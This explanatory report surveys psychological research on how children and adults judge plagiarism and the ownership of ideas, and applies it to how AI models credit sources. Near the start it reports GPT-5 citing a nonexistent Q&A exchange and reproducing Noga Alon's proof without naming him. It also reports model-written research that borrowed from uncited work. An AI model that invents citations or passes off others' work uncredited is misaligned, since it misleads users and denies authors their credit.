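# Intuitions about owning ideas and how AI models should handle credit

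## What does it mean to own an idea, and why does the question arise for AI models?

People care who wrote a story or worked out a proof, and many of them object when someone else takes the credit. Psychologists study these reactions by describing cases of copying to children and adults and asking what they think. Copying here means reproducing someone else's words, idea or style, with or without saying so, and the term is neutral. This research now has a practical use because AI models explain, quote, paraphrase and write on other people's behalf, and the companies that build them have to decide when a model should name the person the words or idea came from.

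A case from 2025 shows the difficulty. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, gave OpenAI's model GPT-5 a question they had wondered about for years. It concerned codes, which are sets of strings of 0s and 1s that satisfy a list of checks. They wanted to know how few checks a code needs to exclude every string that marks all the links within some group of points in a network of n points. A simple argument shows that about n checks are enough. GPT-5 at first answered that fewer would not work and gave faulty arguments, one of which cited a nonexistent exchange on a question-and-answer site. When the researchers challenged it, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that the code needs at least n/2 checks (rounded down). Guruswami and Gopalan then showed themselves that this many checks are also enough, which gave them an exact answer.

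Soon afterwards they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon, whom GPT-5 had not mentioned, had published the same answer nearly three years earlier. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of researchers' reports, they write that GPT-5's proof was "exactly the same as Alon's".

GPT-5 may not have been repeating Alon's argument. Its proof rests on a classical theorem that any specialist could have used. On other attempts, it set the problem up correctly but proved something weaker, which is a little odd if it was repeating a known proof. Guruswami and Gopalan say only that it "appears" to have reproduced his proof. But after learning of Alon's paper, they put the question afresh to GPT-5 Pro, and it gave them the author, the title and the number of the theorem.

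Gupta and Pruthi (2025) found the same thing on a larger scale in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They asked 13 experts to look for existing work behind 50 research documents that language models had written. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched step for step, or borrowed significantly from it. None of those documents acknowledged the source. These were attempts at new research, so the figure doesn't measure how often models leave out a name in everyday explanations. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, a working group of mathematicians also complained that models frequently fail to properly cite the human works they synthesise.

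### How ideas differ from objects

Someone whose idea is copied still has it, unlike someone whose bicycle is stolen. Alon still has his proof after others learned it from GPT-5, so it is not obvious at first what he could have lost.

In *The Property in Intellectual Property*, Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026) argue that the loss is one of credit, because an idea can spread without limit but "audiences can allocate full credit only once". Had Guruswami and Gopalan published without finding Alon's paper, readers would have admired them for a proof that Alon devised, and would have underestimated Alon. This would have harmed the readers too, by giving them a wrong view of who is good at what.

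Co-authors share credit, and listeners can credit one person for writing a song and another for singing it. Darcy and colleagues concede that their account fits best where a work has a single, clearly identified author. Even so, two people cannot both receive full credit for the same piece of work.

In some occupations, people are also rewarded mostly with credit. The newsletter writer profbachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that a mathematician can spend years on one theorem and get nothing directly for it except a line on a CV. Grants, promotion and tenure come later, as a result of other people citing the theorem. A mathematician whose proof goes uncited can therefore lose money even though nobody has taken any from them.

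### Permission, payment, attribution and secrecy

When people say that an idea is "theirs", they may mean that others need their permission to use it, or that others should pay for it. They may want attribution, which is saying who made a work or had an idea. Or they may want secrecy, which is control over whether anyone else learns of the idea. People arguing about AI tend to treat these claims as one, but a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

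Ghostwriting separates attribution from permission and payment. A ghostwriter agrees to the arrangement and is paid for the work, and the book then appears under the client's name. If anything is wrong with that, it has to do with attribution.

In the summer of 2026, the mathematician Stephen Miller complained about one of ten mathematical results that OpenAI had published from an unreleased model. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, but presented it as original. Miller's paper was public, so anyone could use the argument without asking or paying, but he wanted acknowledgement. OpenAI told the magazine that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to its paper.

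When it announced the results, OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, and that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent what happened. This principle is reasonable, but it deals with who or what wrote the proof, while Miller was asking where the argument in it came from. A paper can fully disclose its use of AI and still not credit Miller.

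A few weeks later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had settled a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related questions and had not yet published. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it learned about from their work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played any part. OpenAI replied that it had not accessed their specific user data. It said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the two approaches appear to be different.

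The facts are still disputed, but if Buckmaster's suspicion is correct, a footnote thanking him would not have put things right. Unlike Miller in 2016, he had not yet chosen to let anyone else have the idea.

The argument over training data centres on permission. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks that nobody use mathematicians' work to train models without consent, and that people who use the models make an effort to find and credit sources. These requests are separate, because a company could license every paper it trains on and sell a model that never names an author, or train on papers without asking and sell a model that cites them all.

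### Plagiarism, copyright and moral rights

Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. For federally supported health research, the US Code of Federal Regulations, under the heading *Plagiarism* (2024), defines it similarly as "appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit". The definition covers near-verbatim copying that materially misleads readers about what the author contributed. It excludes stock phrases that describe a common method, the reuse of one's own work, and credit disputes between former collaborators. According to *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the rule containing this definition took effect on January 1, 2025, and has applied to institutions since January 1, 2026.

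The remedy for plagiarism is attribution, which can be more or less precise. "Noga Alon proved this" attributes the result to a person. A citation, such as the "N. Alon, *Graph-Codes*, Theorem 1.6" that GPT-5 Pro eventually supplied, is attribution precise enough for a reader to find the source.

Whether a model can plagiarise is less clear, since GPT-5 never said that the proof was its own discovery. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that models are usually careful not to claim a discovery, but when a user asks, they report that they could not find the result by searching. The user then announces it as new, so the false claim is made by a person who believes it. Mossel calls this plagiarism whatever anyone intended. He also grants that models sometimes cite correctly and that common knowledge needs no credit. That exception covers most of what models explain day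 to day, but not Alon's proof, which one identifiable person worked out recently.

Copyright is the legal right to control copies of a fixed expression, such as the text of a novel or a recording of a song. It does not cover the idea expressed. The US Copyright Act, as quoted in *Black Box Absorption* (2025), denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Copyright can therefore protect Alon's sentences but not the argument they set out. Nobody owns a public idea under copyright, though patents can protect inventions under different rules.

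Moral rights come closer to what Miller was asking for. They are an author's legal rights to be named and to object to distortion of the work, and they are separate from the right to be paid. They appear in Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and are strongest in continental Europe. In France, an author cannot sell them and they do not expire. US law gives them only minimal, patchy recognition, as Darcy and colleagues note. Because moral rights attach to works, even a French court would protect an author's name on a text but not their credit for the argument in it.

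Much plain copying is both plagiarism and copyright infringement, but each also occurs without the other, as Darcy and colleagues show in stories they wrote for their experiments. In one, Alex spends months devising the plot of a short story and explains it aloud to a coworker, Brian. Weeks later Brian publishes a story with the same plot under his own name. Brian has plagiarised but has not infringed copyright, because Alex had only told him an idea and had written nothing that Brian could copy.

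In another story, James writes fan fiction about the characters of a popular fantasy series. He posts it for free and states clearly that someone else created the characters and their world. This is not plagiarism, but Darcy and colleagues class it as illegal because James did not have the right to adapt the series. They admit that their legal labels are simplified, and a real case would depend on the country and the details.

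### Four situations for a model

A model's default behaviour is what it does when neither the user nor the operator (the business building a product on the model) has said what they want. Unlike a scholar who forgets to mention Alon once, a model repeats its default in every conversation where the question comes up, so developers have reason to think about it in advance. Four situations need separate thought.

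- A user asks a question and the model answers from training memory, meaning what it can produce from its training alone, without looking anything up. GPT-5's proof seems to have come about this way. Mossel points out that the user cannot reliably tell whether such an answer paraphrases one source or blends many.
- The model answers by retrieval: it looks up documents while answering, or the user supplies them, so it has a source in front of it. Naming the source is much easier here, although Mossel notes that the match between claims and documents is still imperfect.
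- A user asks for style imitation, which is new work in another person's recognisable manner that does not reproduce any particular work. A request for a poem about trains in the manner of a living poet is an example.
- The model drafts something that the user will sign, such as a cover letter, an essay for a course or a short story for a magazine. The audience, meaning the people who will read or judge the finished text, may never learn that a model took part.

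A single piece of work can pass from one situation to another. Guruswami and Gopalan began with an answer that apparently came from GPT-5's training data. If they had asked GPT-5 to write up the proof for a journal, they would have put their names on its draft, and the paper would have reached every reader without crediting Alon.

### What an intuition is

The evidence on how people react to copying consists largely of intuitions, which in this research means quick judgments about a case. Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, gives "this is hers" and "that is not mine" as examples, and traces such judgments to two mental systems, one dealing with competition over resources and the other with cooperation. Boyer applies the theory to bus seats and places in a queue as well as to ordinary property, so people can feel that something is "hers" even if no law says so.

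Researchers usually collect these judgments with a vignette study, an experiment in which participants judge short stories that differ in one planned respect. The stories about Brian and James come from a looser version of this method. Darcy and colleagues gave each of 1,355 people in the United States one story and asked them to rate the conduct in it on a six-point scale of acceptability. Of the 170 who read a story like Brian's, 94% rated the conduct in the unacceptable half of the scale, compared with 4% of the 169 who read one like James's. Darcy and colleagues had classified Brian's conduct as lawful and James's as unlawful, so most participants' judgments went against the legal classification.

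Darcy and colleagues explain this with the reputational account, the theory that people condemn plagiarism mainly because credit goes to the wrong person. The contrast between these two stories alone cannot establish that theory, because the stories also differ in other ways. Brian betrays a coworker who trusted him, while James is a hobbyist who earns nothing, and either difference could affect a reader's judgment.

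Knowing that 94% of participants condemn Brian gives a developer some idea of which defaults users and authors will regard as taking something that belongs to someone else. But such percentages describe only the participants' judgments, and do not by themselves settle whether Brian did wrong or what a model ought to do in a similar position.

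## When do children start to object to copying?

Children start to object to copying at about five or six. The main evidence is three studies that the psychologists Kristina Olson and Alex Shaw ran at Yale and reported in *No fair, copycat!* (2011). As Jarrett (2010) describes in *By what age do children recognise that plagiarism is wrong?*, the children judged characters in short stories and puppet videos about an art class. In some, two characters each thought of their own idea for a drawing, and in others, one character copied the other's drawing. The children then rated how much they liked each character and how bad each one was.

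Olson and Shaw began with adults and children aged 7, 9 and 11. The participants judged a character who made an original drawing, one who copied someone else's, and one whose drawing matched someone else's purely by chance. They liked the copier less than the other two. A copied drawing and an accidental match look equally like the original, so the participants must have been reacting to how the character arrived at the drawing. To someone who thinks this way, it would matter how GPT-5 arrived at Noga Alon's proof.

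Olson and Shaw then tested children aged three to six. Those aged five and six rated the copier more harshly than the original drawer, but those aged three and four did not. Olson and Shaw found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison and looked at the children's reasons. Children who rated the copier badly talked about copying, which makes it less likely that they were just bored by two identical pictures. Olson, Shaw and two colleagues later found the same objection among five- and six-year-olds in the United States, Mexico and China, according to the University of Washington's *No one likes a copycat, no matter where you live* (2014).

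### Why younger children don't object

Jarrett reports that three- and four-year-olds gave bad ratings to a character who stole a physical object. They therefore understood the scale and were paying attention, and were indifferent only to the copying of ideas. They might not realise that a drawing can start as one person's idea, or they might realise it and see nothing wrong with using that idea. Olson and Shaw's results fit both explanations.

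It seems less likely that they don't notice copying at all. In *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*, Pesowski, Quy and colleagues gave 160 children aged four and five a box with a button inside. The children could reach the button only by building a tool that fitted through a hole in the top. Each child chose one of ten differently shaped rods and fixed it to a handle. A Cookie Monster puppet, facing away from the child, then built its own tool, which always matched the child's.

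For half of the experiment the hole accepted all ten rods, and 69% of the children said that Cookie Monster had copied them. In the other half only a star-shaped rod fitted, and 40% said he had copied them. The two tools were identical in both cases, so the children considered not only likeness but also whether Cookie Monster might have picked the star because nothing else worked. In a related experiment with toy train tracks, 52 children aged seven to nine suspected copying more often when the tracks took a needlessly long route (67%) than when they took an efficient one (33%).

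Pesowski and colleagues did not test three-year-olds or ask whether copying was bad. But their task was harder than Olson and Shaw's, because the children had to work out whether anyone had copied, whereas the art-class stories showed the copying. My best reading of both sets of results is that most four-year-olds can see that someone has copied and don't mind.

### Who owns an idea

A child can dislike a copycat without thinking that the idea belonged to anyone. Shaw, Li and Olson therefore asked children aged six to eight about ownership directly, to find out whether they apply the rules they already use for objects to ideas (*Children Apply Principles of Physical Ownership to Ideas*, 2012).

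One of these rules is that a thing belongs to whoever gets hold of it first, even if someone else was already trying to get it. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, quotes one of the stories. Steven has been trying to come up with a song about a dragon, without success. Zack sees this and comes up with one. In stories like this one, children tended to say that the song belonged to the person who came up with it. They also said that a stolen idea still belonged to the person who had thought of it.

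The children also reasoned that if one person can refuse to let others use an idea, it probably belongs to that person, as a toy would. Shaw and colleagues replicated their results with other types of idea, but the children did not treat a common word as something a person could own.

A reader who commented on the Jotwell review objected that asking "whose is it?" already implies that a song can belong to somebody. The reader suspected that many children had named an owner even for the common word because an adult was asking. This is a fair criticism of the claim that children see ideas as property. It weakens the finding about rules less, because the wording of the question cannot explain why a child would choose Zack over Steven.

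A newer study gives the reader's worry some support. In *Data ownership judgments in childhood*, Nancekivell, Vanstone and Nishikiori (2026) told 90 children aged five to ten about Sally, who gives a computer game some personal details, such as the street she lives on, and some general facts, such as that houses have kitchens. The children said whether each piece of information belonged to Sally, the game or no one. The older half, who averaged nine, chose Sally more often for the personal details than for the general facts. The younger half, who averaged about six, chose her at similar rates for both, even though they could have answered "no one".

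The children may just have been naming the girl in the story. Nancekivell and colleagues also suggest they could have been applying the rule about who had something first, since Sally had both kinds of information before the game did. Either way, a six-year-old's answer is better evidence of which of two people the child thinks has the stronger claim than of whether the child would think of an idea as property without being asked.

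Most creative work takes both an idea and labour, which can come from different people. In Li, Shaw and Olson's *Ideas versus labor* (2013), each child made two pictures with an adult. For one, the child had the idea and told the adult how to carry it out, and for the other they swapped roles. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Whose idea was that, anyway?*, there were about 60 children, half aged four and half aged six. Almost seven in ten, regardless of age, wanted to take home the picture that used their own idea. This is hard to interpret because an adult had made that picture, and the child may simply have thought it was nicer.

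The children also judged pictures that other people had made, which avoids this problem. When one child had the idea and another drew the picture, the four-year-olds split evenly over who should take it home, while the six-year-olds favoured the child with the idea by nine to one. If about 30 children of each age answered, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Adults can lean the other way and value labor over ideas, as Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2018) reported in *Ideas are cheap*, a follow-up to this work. So six-year-olds have not simply reached a settled adult view early.

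### Retelling a story and claiming it

Shaw and Olson (2015) found in *Whose idea is it anyway?* that children don't object to all copying, though the art-class studies might suggest they do. Shaw and Olson asked children aged six to nine about people who shared stories, some their own and some not. The children thought it acceptable to retell another person's story if the reteller credited that person, but they objected if the reteller claimed to have made it up.

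Shaw and Olson then reversed the situation, with characters who lied by crediting their own story to someone else. The children considered this bad only when the story was poor. They evidently cared about the other person's reputation, since the same sort of lie brought that person undeserved praise for a good story but blame for a poor one.

In their last experiment, Shaw and Olson compared someone who claims another person's idea with someone who takes the idea and credits a third person. Only the first plagiarist stands to gain, but the children judged both equally bad. Shaw and Olson conclude, in a version of the reputational account, that children dislike plagiarism because it takes credit away from the person who earned it, whether or not the plagiarist benefits. The "equally bad" result is the weakest support for this account, because an experiment can miss a small difference and adults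 do seem to make the distinction. *Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026) cites an experiment in which adults judged people more harshly for claiming an idea themselves than for crediting it to a third party.

The story experiments also suggest another way to read the drawing studies. A character who copies a drawing in class and says nothing lets everyone assume that the idea was the character's own. When five-year-olds complain about "copying", they may be objecting to this implied claim or to the use of another child's idea. To find out which, researchers would need to show them a character who copies a drawing and says so.

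### Is the objection taught?

Children may learn to object to copying from classroom rules, since the objection appears at about the age when many of them start school, five or six, and teachers tell them to do their own work. Jarrett noted in 2010 that the objection could come from cognitive development or from exposure to formal rules about copying. If it comes from classroom rules, people who grew up with different rules may not share it, and a default that AI developers base on it would suit some users better than others.

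Shaw, Li and Olson asked the narrower question of whether people apply ownership to ideas because they have been taught about copyright and intellectual property. Their results make this unlikely, since few six-year-olds know anything about copyright. The study in three countries also suggests this is unlikely, because the older children agreed even though the countries differ in how strongly they protect intellectual property. But a teacher can forbid copying without mentioning the law, and children in all three countries could have had teachers who forbade it.

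The children's selectiveness is better evidence that they weren't just applying a simple rule they had been taught. Shaw and Olson's participants did not condemn someone who retold a story and named its author, as they should have if they had learned only "don't copy." They also did not condemn someone who falsely gave a friend credit for a good story, which "don't lie" would forbid. Children are also unlikely to have been taught who owns a dragon song that one boy tried to write and another boy wrote. Still, these children were between six and nine, and had had time to learn subtler lessons, such as thanking people who help and not blaming others for their own mistakes.

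Adults also teach children to copy. Olson gives the example of learning to write, where everyone copies the same letter A and nobody calls it plagiarism. Preschool children imitate adults so faithfully that they often reproduce steps that serve no purpose, and adults praise them for learning this way. At some point they have to work out that they may copy the teacher's A but not their neighbour's drawing. Three- and four-year-olds who see nothing wrong with a copied drawing may just be applying a rule that has worked well for them everywhere else. If so, they need to learn the exception, and school is an obvious place to learn it.

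According to Jotwell, Shaw and colleagues suggest that children first learn what it means to own an object and later extend this to ideas. Adults may prompt this by stating rules, or children may notice how much the people around them value new ideas. Shaw and colleagues also suggest that the effect may be weaker in less individualist cultures.

Jarrett notes that children have a rudimentary understanding of ownership, at least of objects, by the age of two. The Association for Psychological Science's *Property Values* describes an experiment in which children and adults judged what other people could do to a girl's teddy bear and to her hair. In both cases, they thought an action was permissible if she approved and impermissible if she didn't. According to the article, this is a sign that ownership may have a natural basis, as an extension of people's rights over their own bodies. That may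 be right, but parents spend years telling toddlers whose toy is whose and not to pull anyone's hair, so early and consistent teaching could also explain these judgments.

Nancekivell and colleagues give experience a larger role. In a second study, they asked 128 children aged five to twelve who should be in charge of Sally's information. Children aged eight and over chose Sally more often for her personal details than for general facts, while those aged five to seven made no clear distinction. Nancekivell and colleagues note that children also extend ownership to ideas and digital files during middle childhood. They suspect that the change comes when children have to decide about such things for themselves. Their studies cannot confirm this, because older children differ from younger ones in many ways besides experience.

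Researchers could separate age from schooling by comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a year of lessons. None of the studies of copying made this comparison. The studies do give good reason to think that children can object to plagiarism without knowing about copyright or memorising a rule for each case. We still don't know whether children would object if no adult had ever told them not to copy.

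### Newer studies and AI

Most of what psychologists know about children and ideas comes from one small group. In 2026, Nancekivell and colleagues reviewed earlier work and named three studies of how children think about ideas, all of which Shaw and Olson co-wrote. Shaw's website lists papers from 2023 but no study of children's reactions to plagiarism after 2015. The group has found the change at age five or six each time it has looked, but replication by an independent team would make the finding more secure.

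There also seems to be no study in which children judge a robot or an AI model that copies. Shaw co-wrote a 2023 paper on when children think it is all right to give a robot less, but it doesn't cover copying by robots.

*Using Generative AI to Co-Design Digital Mental Health Interventions With Adolescents* describes workshops in which teenagers in rural South Africa used AI to make material like that in a mental health app. All of them preferred the pictures they had generated with Midjourney, an image model, to the app's own. Yet most thought it morally unacceptable to use AI for pictures because it could put artists at a disadvantage, which sounds more like a worry about artists' livelihoods than about who gets the credit. Most accepted AI-written stories, but one participant, who had supplied only a topic, was unhappy that "I am not the one who did the job". The six-year-olds who favoured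 the child with the idea over the child who did the drawing might have given this participant more credit for the story.

Brake and colleagues tested adults on a related case, in which a person passes off a chatbot's work as their own. They told 315 people in the United States about Emma, who enters a poetry contest with a poem she did not write. On an immorality scale from 1 to 7, participants rated her 5.67 on average if ChatGPT had written the poem, 5.65 if a friend had written it for her, and 6.18 if she had taken an obscure poem from the internet. Adults therefore condemn Emma strongly even when no human author loses credit. If Shaw and Olson are right that children mainly mind credit being taken from the person who earned it, six-year-olds should judge her more leniently when ChatGPT wrote the poem. Researchers could test this with the same kind of stories.

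## Why do people object to copying?

Silver and Shaw (2017), in *No Harm, Still Foul*, made up a story to find out why adults object to plagiarism. A graduate student named John finds a worn-out notebook in a gutter. It has no name in it, looks more than 20 years old, and contains dozens of beautiful love poems. John has no way of finding the poet, and he decides to publish the poems. At least five explanations for the objection to plagiarism are possible, and they lead to different predictions about how adults will judge John.

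- Copying may take someone's property. The poet seems to have thrown the poems away. If that ended the poet's ownership, John can publish them however he likes. If it didn't, he is taking them whichever name he prints on the cover.
- Copying may harm the author, who loses recognition or income. A poet whom nobody can identify has little of either to lose, so people should hardly mind what John does.
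- Copying may break a rule about permission. John asked nobody, so he does wrong whether he publishes the poems under his own name or anonymously.
- Plagiarism may be wrong because it is a lie. In that case people should object only if John puts his own name on the poems. *No one knows what it’s like to be the bad man* (2012), a post on a statistics blog, includes a blunt version of this view, addressed to plagiarists: "The real victim of your crime is not the other writer" but the reader, whose trust they have betrayed.
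- Plagiarism may be wrong because it brings false credit, which is admiration or gratitude that someone receives for work they did not do. Again, people should object only if John uses his own name, but they should object more the more admiration he gets. This is the core of the reputational account.

Only on the last two explanations does it matter whose name is on the cover.

### Credit and money

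Silver and Shaw gave the notebook story to 56 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some read that John published the poems under his own name and got credit for them. The others read that he published them anonymously and nobody got credit. They then rated how strongly they agreed that "John did something morally terrible", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

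The average was 5.28 when John used his own name and 2.74 when he published anonymously. He took the same poems without asking in both versions, so neither property nor permission can explain the gap. Harm could explain some of it, because a poet who found the book years later would have a harder time claiming poems already published under John's name. Silver and Shaw didn't ask these participants whether John had hurt the poet.

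People might also have assumed that John would earn more as a named author, so Silver and Shaw separated credit from money in a second experiment. John and a friend, Frank, find the notebook together and agree that Frank will be listed as the author while John keeps all the profits. The 58 participants rated both men and judged Frank (5.81) somewhat worse than John (5.27). The gap was wider counting only each participant's first rating (5.96 for Frank and 4.91 for John).

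Participants therefore judged taking the credit to be worse than taking the money, but they also judged the man who took the money harshly. In the first experiment, the John who published anonymously had scored only 2.74. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but people evidently minded either the profit or the help John gave Frank in fooling readers.

Silver and Shaw warn against generalising from this ranking. They expect people to judge a scientist who made billions from a colleague's idea for a cancer drug, without claiming the idea as their own, much more harshly than one who stole a colleague's joke. They also point out that a reputation as a good writer can bring in money later, so Frank was not giving up money altogether.

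### Does the author have to lose anything?

Silver and Shaw next measured harm directly. They told 121 people about Sarah, an aspiring singer-songwriter who heard her friend Ruby play a song at home and performed it at a concert without telling Ruby. In some versions Ruby had written the song, and in others it was an obscure old folk tune. Sarah either told the audience where the song came from or claimed to have written it.

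Participants condemned Sarah far more when she claimed to have written the song (6.00) than when she gave the right source (3.90). Whether it was a folk tune or a song Ruby wrote made little difference to their moral ratings (4.85 and 5.12), even though they saw less harm to the author when it was a folk tune (3.49, against 4.75).

Silver and Shaw go a little too far in concluding that people condemn plagiarism even when they disagree that it did any harm. The 3.49 average includes people who read that Sarah had honestly introduced the song as a folk tune. Those who read that she had claimed it as her own gave an average harm rating of 4.03, almost exactly neutral. They seem to have been unsure whether she had hurt anyone, perhaps because a song that old might still have an author or a community behind it.

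The participants also rated whether Sarah had "falsely benefitted from someone else's work". Those who agreed more strongly condemned her more. When Silver and Shaw controlled for these ratings, the effect of claiming the song fell from 2.12 points to 0.51. They take this as evidence that false benefit is what people object to.

I would not put much weight on that analysis. Participants had already judged Sarah's behaviour morally, and someone who has just called it terrible will probably also agree that she benefited falsely. The statement also doesn't mention reputation, so participants may have been thinking of concert fees.

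Another of the experiments is better evidence against harm as the explanation, because the author gains from the plagiarism. Dr. Mark, a young psychologist, helps Dr. Kim clear out her office before she retires. He finds a brilliant paper that she wrote 15 years ago and will never publish. In one version he publishes it under both their names, although he did none of the work, and both of them become better known. In another he publishes it under her name alone, and in a third he leaves it unpublished.

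The 152 participants rated Mark's behaviour from 1 (totally morally right) to 7 (totally morally wrong). They gave him 5.69 for adding his name, 4.04 for publishing under Kim's name alone and 3.26 for not publishing. They also thought Kim's reputation gained about equally from both kinds of publication. So people will condemn a plagiarist even when they think he has helped the author's reputation.

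However, Kim never agreed to the favour. Participants thought it worse to publish under her name alone than not to publish at all, and Silver and Shaw attribute this to the lack of permission. Other people may also have lost out, because young psychologists compete for jobs and Mark now has an unearned advantage. Silver and Shaw acknowledge that people may see reputation as a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss. Their example is a student who copies from a textbook in a class graded on a curve.

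### Lying and permission

To test whether people simply dislike lies, Silver and Shaw told 60 people one of two versions of the song story. In one, Ruby writes the song and Sarah claims it. In the other, Sarah writes it and tells the audience that Ruby did. Sarah lies about the author both times, but participants rated her 6.58 for taking credit and 2.76 for giving it away. Shaw and Olson had found something similar with children, who minded a character giving away credit only when the story was poor.

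Lying is therefore not enough to make people angry. The two versions do differ in other ways, since Sarah takes nothing from Ruby and needs nobody's permission when she performs her own song. People also mind selfish lies more than generous ones, and someone who favours the lie explanation could point to this. But Sarah's selfish gain here is false credit, so anyone who makes this argument accepts most of the reputational account.

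Brake and colleagues found more evidence that some lies seem minor. Their character Emma enters a poetry contest with a poem she didn't write. In one experiment, 111 people also judged her for claiming to have spent weeks on a poem she had written in an hour, and they did not condemn this strongly. This is slightly hard to explain on the reputational account as well, because Emma presumably tells this lie to impress people. Perhaps she gains less from it because the poem is still hers.

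Silver and Shaw tested permission with 297 people and three versions of Sarah's story. Ruby either knew nothing about the performance, let Sarah use the song and take credit for it, or sold her the right to do both. On the scale from totally right to totally wrong, participants gave Sarah the following ratings for claiming that she wrote it:

- 6.44 if Ruby did not know
- 4.97 if Ruby had agreed
- 4.51 if Sarah had paid.

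When Sarah named Ruby as the author, the ratings were much lower, at 3.38, 2.21 and 2.04. People therefore objected to false credit even when the author had sold it. Neither a lack of permission nor harm to Ruby easily explains this objection.

But Silver and Shaw also write that condemnation of the false claim did not differ across the three versions, which contradicts their figures. Permission and payment together lowered the rating by almost two points, to only about half a point above neutral. Permission evidently matters a great deal, even if it is not the whole explanation.

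Brake and colleagues found the same with 589 new participants. When a friend had written Emma's poem, participants rated her 5.88 for immorality if the friend had asked her not to share it with anyone, and 4.04 if the friend had told her to use it any way she liked. Some of that difference may be because Emma broke a confidence, since "please do not share this" is a request for secrecy as well as a refusal of credit.

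In their last experiment, Brake and colleagues removed most of the other people Emma might have wronged. This time she sent the poem to a private foundation that gave a small cash prize to every good entry and did not announce the results, so she didn't take a prize from a competitor or win public admiration. Participants still rated her 5.11 when the poem came from a blog whose author had allowed her to use it, but only 3.96 when it came from a friend who had also given permission.

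Brake and colleagues conclude that people object both to harming authors and to benefiting falsely. Their idea of benefit is broader than the one in the reputational account, since Emma gained money and hardly any reputation. The result needs some caution because 236 people failed the attention checks or skipped the question, leaving 408. Still, it suggests that people dislike unearned rewards in general, including false credit.

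### Why would anyone mind false credit?

Ruby has an obvious reason to mind losing credit for her song, but it is less obvious why a stranger should care that Sarah has too much. Silver and Shaw suggest that people need to know what others are good at so that they can choose whom to trust, learn from and work with, and a plagiarist makes this harder for everyone.

This assumes that claiming other people's ideas makes someone look better. *It's my idea! Reputation management and idea appropriation* (Altay, Majima and Mercier, 2020) tested this in six online experiments with 2,811 people, and replicated them with English and Japanese participants. People seemed more competent when they shared a valuable idea, especially when they presented it as their own. But people who claimed a bad idea looked less competent, and those caught claiming someone else's idea looked less moral.

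People seem to take these risks into account. Altay and colleagues found that participants were more likely to claim good ideas when they wanted to look competent, and less likely to do so when the chance of getting caught was higher. This fits the reputational account well, because disapproval of plagiarists would help keep claims of authorship believable. But any penalty for plagiarism would have the same effect, so the finding doesn't show that people disapprove for that reason.

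Darcy and colleagues extended the account by distinguishing two traits that an audience can misjudge, competence and warmth, or how much someone does for others. They point out that people consider Isaac Newton more competent than a present-day physics teacher, although the teacher knows more physics, because Newton made the discoveries. Warmth matters because people feel grateful to whoever gives them something useful or moving, and a plagiarist can receive gratitude owed to someone else.

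### Which plagiarist is worse?

If this is right, people should judge plagiarism more harshly the more credit it misdirects. Darcy and colleagues tested this with 657 people in the United States. Each participant read about two plagiarists who differed mainly in one respect and chose whose behaviour was morally worse. The pairs had music, text and image versions. The music pairs were as follows.

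- Both plagiarists impress a listener with a stolen piece, but one of the composers had written the piece as a graduation gift for that listener and so loses more gratitude. In this pair, 62% chose the plagiarist who had taken the gift.
- One plagiarist says he wrote the piece especially for the listener's birthday and gets more gratitude as a result. 60% chose him.
- A composer writes an impressive guitar piece and a basic piano piece, and a different person steals each. 63% chose the one who took the guitar piece and looked more competent.
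- One plagiarist sends the stolen piece to six friends and the other sends it to one. 72% chose the one with the larger audience.

All four results matched Darcy and colleagues' predictions, and none is likely to be due to chance. But three of the four majorities were modest, and participants could not answer that the two were equally bad. Someone who saw almost no difference still had to pick one, so a 60% majority could reflect a very slight preference. Darcy and colleagues acknowledge that this format can exaggerate differences.

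The other explanations also fit some of these results. The plagiarist who mentions a birthday tells an extra lie, and the one with six friends lies six times. The guitar piece might be more valuable property than the piano piece. Still, the experiment shows that people make finer distinctions than "plagiarism is wrong", and that several of these distinctions correspond to how much credit is at stake.

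### Eight cases

Darcy and colleagues' other experiment covered more than ordinary plagiarism. Its eight kinds of case included Brian's stolen plot and James's fan fiction. Depending on the case, the versions were about text, music, pictures or mathematical explanations. The table describes the text versions. Answers of 1 to 3 count as "unacceptable".

| Case | Legal status, according to Darcy and colleagues | Found it unacceptable | Average rating (1 = completely unacceptable, 6 = completely acceptable) |
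|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a coworker's written story as one's own | Illegal | 95% | 1.31 |
| Publishing a story with a plot that a coworker had explained aloud, without credit | Legal | 94% | 1.36 |
| Publishing a forgotten novel by a long-dead author as one's own | Legal | 93% | 1.54 |
| Submitting an AI-written story as one's own | Ambiguous | 86% | 2.04 |
| Paying a ghostwriter and taking credit for the book | Legal | 85% | 2.00 |
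| Using a pen name for a violently racist novel | Legal | 82% | 2.07 |
| Using a pen name for an uplifting novel | Legal | 7% | 5.33 |
| Posting free fan fiction that credits the original creator | Illegal | 4% | 5.55 |

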